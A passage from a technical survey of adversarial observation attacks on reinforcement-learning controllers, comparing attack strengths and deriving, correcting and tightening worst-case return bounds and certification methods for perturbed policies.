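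The largest comparison so far comes from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They attacked each victim with 1,296 PA-AD adversaries, 600 SA-RL adversaries and 432 versions of robust Sarsa, and tested each attacker over 1,000 episodes. A companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), uses the same attackers on further victims. Together, the papers cover 33 combinations of robot and training method, and all the training methods are designed for robustness.

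Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, found the lowest return for 17 of these victims, SA-RL for 12 and PA-AD for four. Many of the differences are tiny, but some are large enough to change the conclusion about how robust a victim is. The table shows the lowest return each attack achieved.

| Robot and training method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, trained against PA-AD | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
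| HalfCheetah, trained against SA-RL | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| Walker2d, trained with Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| Walker2d, trained with RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

Advis and RaC-Mono are the researchers' own training methods. Without robust Sarsa, an evaluator would have put the upper limit for the first victim at 3,737 instead of 1,624.

Robust Sarsa's success is surprising because the method chooses each attack as if the victim will see true observations afterwards. Part of the success may be due to the number of settings tried, since Andam and colleagues tried 432, compared with 30 in the 2021 paper. The success also suggests that adversaries trained by reinforcement learning often stop well short of the optimum, even after a long search.

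The best settings for an attack also depend on the victim. Andam and colleagues tested 432 settings of PA-AD against six kinds of victim and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one victim and reuses the settings on another may therefore overestimate the second victim's robustness.

The averages in these two papers are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An attack that makes a robot fall in one episode out of five may hardly change the interquartile mean. This mean is therefore not an estimate of the expected return, and it isn't strictly an upper bound on the worst-case value.

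Andam and colleagues recommend comparing victims by their lowest return over all attackers, or by their average return over the most damaging few per cent. The average over all attackers can favour a victim that resists most attacks but does very badly against a few. Averaging over the strongest 1%, about 23 of the 2,328 attackers, also makes the result less dependent on one lucky attacker.

A full grid search for one victim takes about 1,382 hours of processor time, of which PA-AD accounts for 935, SA-RL for 275 and robust Sarsa for 172. Andam and colleagues also tried random samples of up to 56 settings for robust Sarsa. Larger samples came closer to the strongest attack from the full grid, but none beat it.

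## How much value can the victim lose for a given shift in its actions?

Attacks can't supply a lower limit on the worst-case value, but Zhang and colleagues give one in Theorem 5 of their 2020 paper. It requires only one fact about the victim, its action shift δ. This is the largest total variation distance between the victim's action distribution at a true state and its distribution at any observation the adversary may show there:

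δ = max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

With R_max as the largest absolute reward in the MDP, the theorem reads:

max_s [V_π(s) − V_π∘ν*(s)] ≤ α δ, where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

The left side is the victim's largest loss from any starting state under the optimal adversary. The victim's worst-case value is therefore at least its ordinary value minus αδ, which a designer can calculate without searching for the worst attack. The constant α depends on the rewards and the discount factor but not on the policy, so for a given problem the designer can lower the limit on the loss only by lowering δ. When δ = 0, as for the coin-tossing driver, the limit is zero.

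The limit has the right form, but its printed constant, α, is slightly too small. A problem with three states violates the limit, and replacing α with 2R_max/(1 − γ)² corrects the theorem.

### What one wrong action costs

On the two-position road, one false reading in the lane lowers the careful policy's value by 0.9, and permanent false readings lower it by 9. In every second of the permanent attack, the car takes an action that is 0.9 worse than the right one, measured by the action values without an attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, these losses add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

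The same accounting works for any victim and any rule ν. Let c(s) be the cost of a single false observation in state s, after which the victim sees only true ones:

c(s) = V_π(s) − Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Q_π(s, a)

If the attack continues, the victim loses c(s) now, plus whatever it loses from the next state onwards:

V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) = c(s) + γ Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [V_π(s′) − V_π∘ν(s′)]

The bracket on the right is the left side again, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

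V_π(s₀) − V_π∘ν(s₀) = E[c(s₀) + γ c(s₁) + γ² c(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the attacked victim visits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this performance-difference identity in a slightly different notation and refer to Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper for its proof.

The identity also explains the attack on the example with X, Y and Z, where the optimal adversary begins by raising the victim's reward. The lie in X causes a loss of 10 − 11 = −1, which is a gain for the victim. The lie in Z, one step later, causes a loss of 10 − (−7) = 17. With the second loss discounted by 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3, which is the drop from 10 to −4.3.

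To turn the identity into a limit, one has to know how large c(s) can be. V_π(s) is the average of the action values under π(·|s), so

c(s) = Σ_a [π(a|s) − π(a|ν(s))] Q_π(s, a)

A false observation moves probability from some actions to others. The amount moved is the total variation distance, which is at most δ. The harm would be greatest if all of this probability moved from the action with the highest value to the action with the lowest. Therefore c(s) is at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest action values in s.

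No return can lie outside the range from −R_max/(1 − γ) to R_max/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). The cost per step is then at most 2R_max δ/(1 − γ). Discounting and adding over all steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ), and the result is

V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) ≤ 2 R_max δ / (1 − γ)²

for every state s and every rule ν within B, including the optimal one.

### Two runs that share their luck

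This limit is too high because it counts the full difference between the best and worst possible returns as lost for each wrong action, even if an earlier wrong action has already ruined the run. The victim's total loss can't exceed that difference.

A coupling argument counts the victim's loss of value only once. Two copies of the victim start in the same state, one attacked and one not. At each step, their actions match as often as their two distributions allow, so the copies act differently with probability at most δ. As long as their actions match, the same random draw sets the next state for both copies, so they reach the same states and collect the same rewards.

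Let T be the first step at which the two copies differ. They earn the same rewards before T. From T onwards, each copy's remaining return lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so their total discounted returns differ by at most 2γ^T R_max/(1 − γ).

The attack does most harm if the copies separate as early as possible, that is, if they differ with the full probability δ at every step. The chance that T equals t is then (1 − δ)^t δ, and the average discount is

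E[γ^T] = δ + γ(1 − δ)δ + γ²(1 − δ)²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ + γδ)

Multiplying this by the largest possible difference gives a sharper limit:

V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) ≤ 2 R_max δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]

For very small δ, the γδ term hardly matters and the two limits nearly agree. At δ = 1, the sharper limit equals 2R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference between two returns, while the simpler one is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. For the driver who holds with probability 0.9 on "lane" and 0.6 on "verge", δ is 0.3 and γ is 0.9. The simpler limit is 60 and the sharper one is about 16.2.

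The coupling argument does not use the assumption that the adversary's rule stays the same over time, so it also covers an adversary that alters every tenth frame or takes its earlier false observations into account, as long as each false observation comes from B(s).

### Three states that break the printed limit

A small example tests all three limits. In state G, the victim can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in G, or leave, which gives a reward of −1 and takes it to state D. It can never get out of D, where every step gives a reward of −1. The victim always stays when it sees G. When it sees a third state, H, it leaves with probability δ and stays otherwise. The adversary may show G or H when the true state is G, but must report D and H truthfully.

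A run from G never reaches H, which matters only as a false observation that the adversary can show the victim in G. To keep H out of the calculation, suppose that every action there earns −1 and leads to D. The largest absolute reward is then 1, and the action shift is δ, because the victim's behaviour changes only when it observes H in state G.

Take γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Without an attack, the victim earns 1 at every step and its value in G is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The value of D is −2, and leaving G is also worth −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. If the adversary always shows H, the value V of G satisfies

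V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 V) + 0.1 × (−2)

This simplifies to 0.55 V = 0.7, so V ≈ 1.273. The victim loses 2 − 1.273 = 0.727.

| Limit on the loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in Theorem 5 | 2 × [1 + 0.5/0.25] × 0.1 | 0.6 |
| From the performance-difference identity | 2 × 0.1/0.25 | 0.8 |
| From the coupling argument | 2 × 0.1/(0.5 × 0.55) | 0.727 |
| Actual loss | 2 − 0.7/0.55 | 0.727 |

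The actual loss exceeds the printed limit. The example uses no simulation or trained network, so a reader can check it with a calculator.

The coupling limit equals the loss exactly, here and for any other δ and γ. While the two copies agree, both earn 1 per step, and they separate with probability exactly δ at each step. Afterwards the unattacked copy earns 1 on every step and the attacked copy loses 1, so their future returns differ as much as possible. No smaller limit that uses only R_max, γ and δ holds in G.

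That is a stronger property than "tight" means in some of the literature. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight because they are zero when the two policies are identical. Liu and colleagues use the word in the same sense for their limit on the safety cost that an observation attack can cause, which is zero when the perturbation budget is zero or the policy ignores its observations. Such a limit can still be far too high, or, like the printed one, too low, for every policy that does react to its observations.

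### A missing division by 1 − γ

The error has a simple source. Zhang and colleagues base their proof on Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues, who wanted to know how much an agent's return can change in one training update. That theorem compares any two policies π and π′, so it applies here with the perturbed policy π∘ν* as π′. It also contains a function f of the state that the user may choose freely. With f set to zero, as in the proof of Theorem 5, it limits the loss to the sum of two costs:

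- The direct cost is the average reward that π′ gives up by acting differently from π in the states that π visits, divided by 1 − γ.
- The drift cost arises because π′ also leads to different states. It is 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies, where ε is the largest absolute average reward that π′ receives per step in any state.

Both averages weight each state by how often the unattacked victim visits it, with later visits discounted. Achiam and colleagues define these weights as d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s). The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. An average under d is therefore on the scale of a single reward, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives the discounted total.

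The drift term uses a separate lemma, which bounds the sum of absolute differences between the two policies' visit weights by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance. Multiplying by ε converts this difference in visits into a difference in reward per step, and dividing by 1 − γ converts that into a difference in return. The denominator contains (1 − γ)² because the lemma and the last step each divide by 1 − γ.

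Where Zhang and colleagues quote the theorem, the direct cost appears without its division by 1 − γ. They then bound it by 2R_max δ, when the correct bound is 2R_max δ/(1 − γ). The drift cost is correct in their final result, at 2γR_max δ/(1 − γ)². Restoring the missing division gives

2R_max δ/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max δ/(1 − γ)² = 2R_max δ (1 − γ + γ)/(1 − γ)² = 2R_max δ/(1 − γ)²

which is the limit from the performance-difference identity. In state G, the direct cost should be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Together with a drift cost of 0.4, this raises the limit from 0.6 to 0.8.

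Andam and colleagues published a correction in September 2026, six years after the original paper. They trace the wrong constant to the same omission, prove the limit with 2R_max/(1 − γ)² instead, and call the mistake a "minor error".

They are right for most practical purposes. The printed constant equals the correct one multiplied by 1 − γ + γ², which is lowest at γ = 0.5 and approaches 1 as γ approaches 0 or 1. The coupling argument also shows that the printed limit can fail only when δ is below (1 − γ)²/(1 − γ + γ²), where the sharper limit exceeds it. For larger shifts, the printed limit holds in every SA-MDP, although the published proof does not establish this. The table assumes R_max = 1.

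| γ | Printed constant | Correct constant | Shortfall | Printed limit can fail only if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 25% | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 200 | 9% | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 1% | 0.0001 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 1% too small, and only a victim whose action distribution barely changes could exceed the printed bound. The error is a greater concern when certifying a controller with a short horizon.

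*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) repeats the uncorrected constant 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² in a version of the bound that replaces the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The conversion uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. State G satisfies this version despite the error, because Pinsker's inequality is loose here. The KL divergence between the victim's behaviour on G and on H is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, which gives a limit of about 1.38, well above the loss of 0.727.

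*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also uses the printed constant. Its main theorem compares a limit on the loss before and after pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. The constant multiplies both limits, so correcting it changes their values but not the conclusion that pruning never raises the limit.

### A large shift need not cost anything

A small δ guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when δ is large. Suppose a car has to pass a traffic island, and the routes to its left and right are equally long and equally safe. The driving program goes left when the receiver reports the true position and right when it reports a false one. The two action distributions share no action, so δ is 1, its maximum. But the program loses no value, because Q_π is the same for both actions and every c(s) is zero.

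A large action shift therefore doesn't show that the victim is fragile. An attack that maximises the shift may also fail to lower the victim's return, as the maximal action difference attack did against the SA-PPO agent on Ant.

The theorem does allow one conclusion in the other direction. A victim that loses ℓ must have a certain minimum shift, since a smaller one could not have cost that much. Solving the coupling limit for δ gives

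δ ≥ ℓ(1 − γ)² / [2R_max − γ(1 − γ)ℓ]

In state G, this recovers the shift of 0.1 from the loss of 0.727. For the careful driver, who loses 9 with γ = 0.9, it gives only a lower bound of 0.076 on δ, although the true shift is 1.

The same 2017 theorem that guarantees a minimum return for a policy close to a good one can also help the attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues apply it to the attacked policy and the deceptive policy, which they train to earn as little as possible. If the attack brings the victim's behaviour close to the deceptive policy, the victim's return can't be far above that policy's return.

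### Replacing R_max with the spread of the action values

R_max is a crude measure of how much value a wrong action can lose, partly because it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every reward changes no decision and no loss, but it can make R_max, and therefore the limit, many times larger. The coupling argument depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so this difference can replace 2R_max. On the two-position road, where rewards are 0 or 1, this halves the limit.

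A larger gain comes from going back one step in the first derivation. There, c(s) was at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest action values in s, and the range of all possible returns came in only as a limit on that gap. If Δ is the actual gap, or spread, in the state where it is widest, then

V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) ≤ Δ δ / (1 − γ)

For the driver with the shift of 0.3, the value is 8.36 in the lane and 6.55 on the verge. Since the choice of action doesn't affect the immediate reward, the values of the two actions differ by 0.9 × (8.36 − 6.55) ≈ 1.64 in either position. The limit on the loss is 1.64 × 0.3/0.1 ≈ 4.91. Swapping the readings lowers the value from 8.36 to 3.45, which is also a loss of 4.91.

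The match is exact because the attack moves the full 0.3 of probability from the better action to the worse one in both positions and at every step. The careful driver's limit, 0.9 × 1/0.1 = 9, is exact for the same reason.

The table compares the limits on these two drivers with those for state G and for the example with X, Y and Z. The last row shows the largest loss from any starting state.

| Limit | Driver with δ = 0.3 | Careful driver, δ = 1 | State G, δ = 0.1 | X, Y and Z, δ = 1 |
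|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 54.6 | 182 | 0.6 | 364 |
| Corrected | 60 | 200 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Coupling, with R_max | 16.2 | 20 | 0.727 | 40 |
| Coupling, with range of rewards | 8.1 | 10 | 0.727 | 30 |
| Spread of action values | 4.91 | 9 | 0.8 | 170 |
| Actual loss | 4.91 | 9 | 0.727 | 17 |

The last column shows that the formula's limit can be loose. The formula applies the column's widest spread, 17 in state Z, at every step, but the victim passes through Z only once and then stays in Y, where its action no longer matters. The coupling limit is much lower because it allows for only one such fall. Both limits are valid, so a designer can calculate both and use the lower one.

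The spread is small when the victim can recover from a wrong action. On the road, the car can return to its lane a second later, so one mistake reduces its value by at most 0.9 or 1.64. At the edge of a cliff, a wrong action loses all future reward. Unlike R_max, Δ distinguishes between these cases.

The limit based on Δ is more precise, but Δ depends on the victim's policy. R_max can usually be read from the task definition, whereas finding Δ requires the action values Q_π. These are easy to compute when the states fit in a table. For a robot or an Atari game, a neural network has to estimate Q_π, so Δ and the limit are estimates too. Δ also changes during training, so a designer who reduces δ may gain nothing if Δ grows.

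### Averaging over the states the victim visits

The limit is also crude because δ is defined as a maximum over states. One state with a large shift determines the limit for the entire problem, even if the victim almost never visits that state.

Andam and colleagues replace the maximum with an average. Let δ(s) be the largest shift that the adversary can cause in state s. Their corrected theorem implies

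J(π) − J(π∘ν*) ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × E[δ(s)]

where J is the expected return from a given distribution of starting states, and the average uses the visit weights d of the unattacked victim. Strictly, they average the shift that the optimal adversary causes, which can't exceed δ(s).

Suppose false readings shift the driving program's action distribution by 0.5 in a car park and by 0.01 everywhere else, and that the car park accounts for 1% of the discounted visits. The maximum shift is 0.5, but the average is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015. Using the average instead of the maximum lowers the limit by a factor of more than 30.

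Counting only visits without an attack is enough, even though the adversary can drive the victim into states it would never otherwise have entered. By the coupling argument, the attacked copy is in the same state as the unattacked copy until it first acts differently, so only shifts in states that the unattacked copy visits can separate the two. For example, an adversary that can't push the car off its usual route can't exploit a weakness elsewhere. After the two copies separate, the limit already assumes the worst possible future.

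A designer can therefore calculate the average by running the victim in a simulator without an attack and averaging δ(s) over the states it visits. Andam and colleagues point out that existing training methods already penalise this average instead of the maximum. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also uses an average, on the grounds that worst-case limits can be too pessimistic.

But the average gives a weaker guarantee than Theorem 5, because it holds only for the starting distribution behind the visit weights, not for every starting state. If the car later starts from the car park each morning, the old average no longer applies. An average from a finite number of runs also has sampling error, and it can miss a rare state with a large shift.

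Averaging over the states that the attacked victim visits would be more precise still, because the performance-difference identity adds up losses along those runs. Starting from G, the attacked victim spends about 91% of its discounted time in G and the rest in D, where no further damage is possible. Multiplying the limit of 0.8 by this share gives the exact loss, 0.727. However, finding out how often the victim visits each state requires solving for the optimal attack, which already gives the exact loss.

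Achiam and colleagues describe a similar dead end. Their theorem becomes an exact equation if its free function f is the value function of the second policy, here the attacked victim, but that value function is what the theorem is supposed to bound.

Andam and colleagues derive a version that avoids this problem by setting f to the unattacked value V_π. It replaces rewards with advantages, where an action's advantage is its value Q_π(s, a) minus the state's value V_π(s). The direct loss is then the average of c(s) over the unattacked victim's visits, divided by 1 − γ, so it depends on whether the changed actions are worse. In the drift loss, the largest absolute advantage replaces the largest reward.

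This version doesn't always give a tighter limit than the simple reward-based one, which is 60 for the driver with the shift of 0.3. For that driver, the direct term is 4.91, which is the entire loss. The largest absolute advantage is 1.47, which adds a drift term of about 79.5 and brings the total to 84.4.

Much of that excess comes from the last step of the proof. Before that step, the drift loss contains the largest absolute average advantage of the attacked policy in any state, which is only 0.49 for this driver. Stopping there would give a limit of 31.4. This average advantage can't exceed the spread of the action values times δ, so the drift loss before the last step shrinks with the square of the shift. If a designer halves the shift in every state and the action values don't change, the direct loss roughly halves, but this drift loss falls to a quarter.

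## How is the action shift measured, and when is the bound informative?

Most of these limits depend on δ or an average of it, so to use them a designer has to calculate how far a false observation can shift the victim's action distribution. The calculation depends on how the victim turns an observation into an action.

### Gaussian policies

An agent that PPO has trained to control a robot usually follows a Gaussian policy. A neural network reads the observation and outputs a mean action, and the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A false observation moves the mean, while σ normally stays the same. If d is the straight-line distance between the two mean actions, the total variation distance is exactly

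TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) prove this in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Each distribution gives more probability than the other to actions closer to its own mean, so the dividing line runs halfway between the means, at a distance of d/2 from each. The first distribution puts a probability of Φ(d/2σ) on its own side of the line, and the second puts 1 − Φ(d/2σ) there. The gap between these probabilities is the largest for any event, which makes it the total variation distance.

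Suppose a driving program's steering angle has a standard deviation σ of 2 degrees, and a false reading moves its mean by a distance d of 1 degree. Then d/σ is 0.5 and the action shift is about 0.197.

For small d, the formula is close to d/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 d/σ. This first-order approximation is never below the exact value, so it is also an upper limit. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence instead. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), and Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper limit of d/(2σ), about 25% above the first-order approximation.

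The paper's Theorem 6, which it uses for other agents, gives √(2/π) d/σ, twice the correct first-order value. The proof integrates the absolute difference between the two densities but leaves out the factor of ½, although the distance in Theorem 5 includes it.

| d/σ | Exact shift | First-order form | Pinsker | Theorem 6 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.250 | 0.399 |
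| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 1.596 |

The mistake is harmless for safety because it makes the limit on the loss too high. It also doesn't affect training, where the factor of two only rescales a penalty whose weight the designer tunes anyway.

### Policies that add no noise

Some agents, such as those trained with the DDPG algorithm, always take the same action for a given observation. Suppose one of them steers a car by 3 degrees at the true observation and by 3.01 degrees at a false one. The two action distributions have no action in common, so δ is 1, as it would be if the false observation made the car turn around. Total variation distance depends on whether the two actions are identical, not on how similar they are.

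Zhang and colleagues fix this by adding Gaussian noise to the action, after which the formula above applies. With a σ of 1 degree, the difference of 0.01 degrees gives a shift of only 0.004. The designer can add the noise after training, and during training only needs to keep d small. But the guarantee then covers the noisy controller, not the original one. More noise always lowers δ but makes the steering less precise, and with extreme noise the controller becomes something like the coin-tossing driver.

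A DQN agent always takes the action it values most, so its shift in a state is 0 if no permitted observation changes that action, and 1 if any does. A single vulnerable state makes δ equal to 1. The average of δ(s) over the victim's discounted visits is the share of those visits at which the adversary could change the action.

### How small the shift has to be

The corrected linear limit, 2R_max δ/(1 − γ)², is lower than the largest possible loss, 2R_max/(1 − γ), only if δ is below 1 − γ. For a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.025σ in the mean action. With a σ of 2 degrees, the driving program's mean steering angle would have to shift by less than about 0.05 degrees under every permitted false reading.

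The table shows both limits at γ = 0.99 as a share of the largest possible loss.

| Action shift δ | Movement of the mean action | Linear limit | Coupling limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025σ | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.025σ | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.125σ | 500% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.25σ | 1,000% | 92% |

The coupling limit stays below 100% when the action shift δ is below 1, but at a δ of 0.1 it rules out very little. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, so a δ of 0.01 allows about one changed action per horizon. Both limits assume that one changed action can ruin everything that follows.

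The limit based on the spread of action values is much more useful when the designer knows that a single wrong action loses little value. If the loss never exceeds 2R_max, the full range of one step's reward, this limit is informative for every δ below 1, but it is difficult to prove that the loss is this small.

### Searching for the largest shift

Computing δ(s) requires finding the observation in B(s) that changes the victim's output the most. If the victim is a neural network, a gradient search may stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on δ(s), while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

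Suppose a sensor error x between −1 and 1 moves the mean steering angle by r(x) + 2r(−x) degrees, where r(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function r is the most common non-linear step in a neural network. The largest movement is 2 degrees, at x = −1. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.1 ends at x = 1, where the movement is only 1 degree.

Where the search starts matters because the shift is zero at the true observation, its lowest possible value. For the penalty that Zhang and colleagues use with PPO, the gradient there is also zero, so it gives the search no direction. They therefore add random noise to each step and usually take ten steps. The noise gets the search moving but can't guarantee that it finds the global maximum.

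The simplest way to get an upper limit is to pass intervals through the network. In the example, r(x) and r(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the movement can't exceed 1 + 2 = 3 degrees. This limit is valid but too high, because reaching it would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

A convex relaxation keeps track of that connection. It replaces each r with a convex region that contains its graph, bounded above by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, r(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so the movement is at most

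(x + 1)/2 + 2(1 − x)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5x

This is largest at x = −1, where it equals 2, the true maximum. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real function accumulate from layer to layer, so the resulting bound is usually above the true maximum. It is never below the true maximum, because the relaxation only adds possible outputs.

Zhang and colleagues combine intervals with linear relaxations of this kind, and the computation takes a few times as long as running the network once. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, if the mean action moves by at most U(s), then δ(s) ≤ U(s)/(σ√(2π)).

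### Certified actions and the problem of certified return

For a DQN agent, the relaxation gives an upper bound on how much each other action's value could exceed the preferred action's. If none of these bounds is positive, no observation in B(s) can change the action, which is then certified. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions over 50 episodes of four Atari games, with a budget of 1/255.

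| Game | Certified actions |
|---|---|
| Pong | 100% |
| Freeway | 100% |
| BankHeist | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% |

These figures are for agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the relaxation. None of their other agents had any certified actions, including one on Pong that kept its perfect score of 21 under attack. The attack on that agent may have been too weak or the relaxation too loose, and these two results don't show which.

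The linear bound may be uninformative even when the certification rate is high. On BankHeist, 1.6% of actions have no certificate. If uncertified actions make up the same share of discounted visits, the average shift could be as high as 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

Pong allows a stronger conclusion without the bound. If the attack cannot change any action in an episode, the attacked game runs exactly like the unattacked one and ends with the same score. This covers only the starting conditions tested, because nobody can run the game from every possible start.

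In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought a certified return was impossible for most tasks. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, finding the worst return means trying mⁿ sequences of actions (misprinted as nᵐ in their appendix). A 1,000-step episode with RoadRunner's certification rate has 525 uncertified steps, and even two possible actions at each would give about 10¹⁵⁸ sequences. For robots, the relaxation limits how far the action can move, but certifying the return also requires knowing how the robot's surroundings respond to the changed action. They considered that feasible only for the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

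Li and colleagues describe CARRL, a method from the same year that uses a relaxation while the agent is running. It computes a lower bound on each action's value over all states within ε of the observation, then picks the action with the highest lower bound. The values are the network's estimates, so errors in them carry over to the guarantee.

### One limit for the whole network

A relaxation has to start again for every true state. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* instead derives one limit for all states from the network's weights. Each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors, L̃, limits how much the whole network can enlarge it. A false observation at a distance of ε then moves the mean action by at most L̃ε. For a Gaussian policy, this gives

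δ ≤ L̃ε/(σ√(2π))

The bound on the loss follows from Theorem 5. With the paper's settings for Hopper (σ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.075), it is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.033. In the proof, ε is a Euclidean distance, but in the experiments each of Hopper's 11 coordinates can change by up to ε. Correcting for this difference lowers the threshold to about 0.01.

A trained network is unlikely to meet that threshold, because L̃ overestimates the factor for each layer. The experiments use layers of 256 units whose weights start as orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the size of differences, so its true factor is 1. The Frobenius norm, one of the two estimates behind L̃, is 16 for such a matrix, and the other estimate is usually only slightly lower. The paper acknowledges that the limit can be loose.

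Setting weights to zero can't increase L̃, but it can increase the true shift even as the upper limit on that shift falls. The claim in the paper's abstract that "pruning never makes the policy less robust" is based on L̃, so it doesn't follow. For example, if a controller has inputs x and y and mean actions x + y and x − y, an error of length ε moves the pair of mean actions by 1.41ε. Pruning y from the second action raises the largest movement to 1.62ε, while L̃ falls from 2 to 1.73.

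The constant for policies that choose from a finite list of actions is also wrong. These policies use the softmax function to convert action scores into probabilities. The paper's limit on the shift is ¼ of the straight-line distance between the scores under the true observation and those under the false one. Suppose two actions have equal scores, and a false observation raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The probability of the first action rises from 0.5 to about 0.55, a shift of 0.05, but the stated limit is 0.035. Replacing ¼ with 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, corrects the limit for any number of actions.

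The paper also reports a gain of up to 25% in "certified robustness", but its tables contain returns under attack, which can't certify robustness. Pruning often raised those returns, but on Walker2d one pruning method reduced the return under the strongest attack to 81% of the unpruned agent's. The agents kept training between pruning steps, so neither the gains nor this loss directly tests the theorem.

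### Certificates from noisy observations

Certificates of return became possible for agents that use smoothing, which means adding Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. An adversary can move the centre of the noisy observation by at most ε, so the distributions of noisy observations with and without the attack differ by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where σ is now the standard deviation of the observation noise. No network can increase this difference when it maps observations to actions, so the same bound applies to the action shift without any analysis of the network.

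Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use smoothing to certify both actions and returns. For actions, they average the victim's action values over the noise. If these averages are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two highest are q₁ and q₂, the preferred action stays the same for any error shorter than

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

With σ = 0.05, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, this radius is about 0.013.

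For returns over a finite number of steps, Wu and colleagues offer two methods. The first samples many noisy episodes and derives a statistical lower limit on the return. The second searches through the action sequences that an adversary could cause, which can give a tighter limit. This search still branches wherever the adversary can change an action, which is the difficulty Zhang and colleagues had described. Wu and colleagues tested existing robust agents on two Atari games, a highway-driving task and CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

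Policy Smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi also proposed in 2021, certifies the return of the episode as a whole. It gives the adversary one budget ε for the episode, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared errors at each step. According to Li and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst case for a smoothed victim is equivalent to spending the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. The problem then involves only two normal distributions whose means are ε apart. If the unattacked victim reaches a target return with probability p, the attacked victim reaches it with probability at least

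Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

For p = 0.99 and ε = σ, this is about 0.91.

This certificate can be informative where the linear limit isn't. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the adversary can introduce an error of 0.025σ at each one, the size at which the linear limit becomes useless for γ = 0.99. The total budget is 0.025σ × √100 = 0.25σ, and a victim that reached its target 99% of the time without the adversary still does so at least 98% of the time. The budget grows with the size of the error and the square root of the number of steps, so larger errors and longer episodes weaken the guarantee. With 1,000 steps and an error of 0.1σ at each, the guaranteed probability falls to 20%.

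### Certified limits for risk-sensitive returns

The average return may not be what matters in a dangerous task, where one disastrous episode can outweigh many good ones. Li and colleagues therefore certify a lower limit on the exponential utility of the return G:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βG)], with β < 0

This utility is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance of the return, and it approaches the average return as β approaches 0. Suppose an agent earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its average return is 9, but its utility is 7.5 for β = −0.2 and 3.8 for β = −0.6.

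The method extends ReCePS, a 2024 certificate for the ordinary average, and has four steps:

1. The agent adds Gaussian noise to its observations.
2. The method replaces the set of episodes that an attack could produce with a larger set that is easier to handle. This larger set contains every probability distribution over episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one.
3. It finds the lowest utility in this set by solving an equivalent convex problem with only two unknowns.
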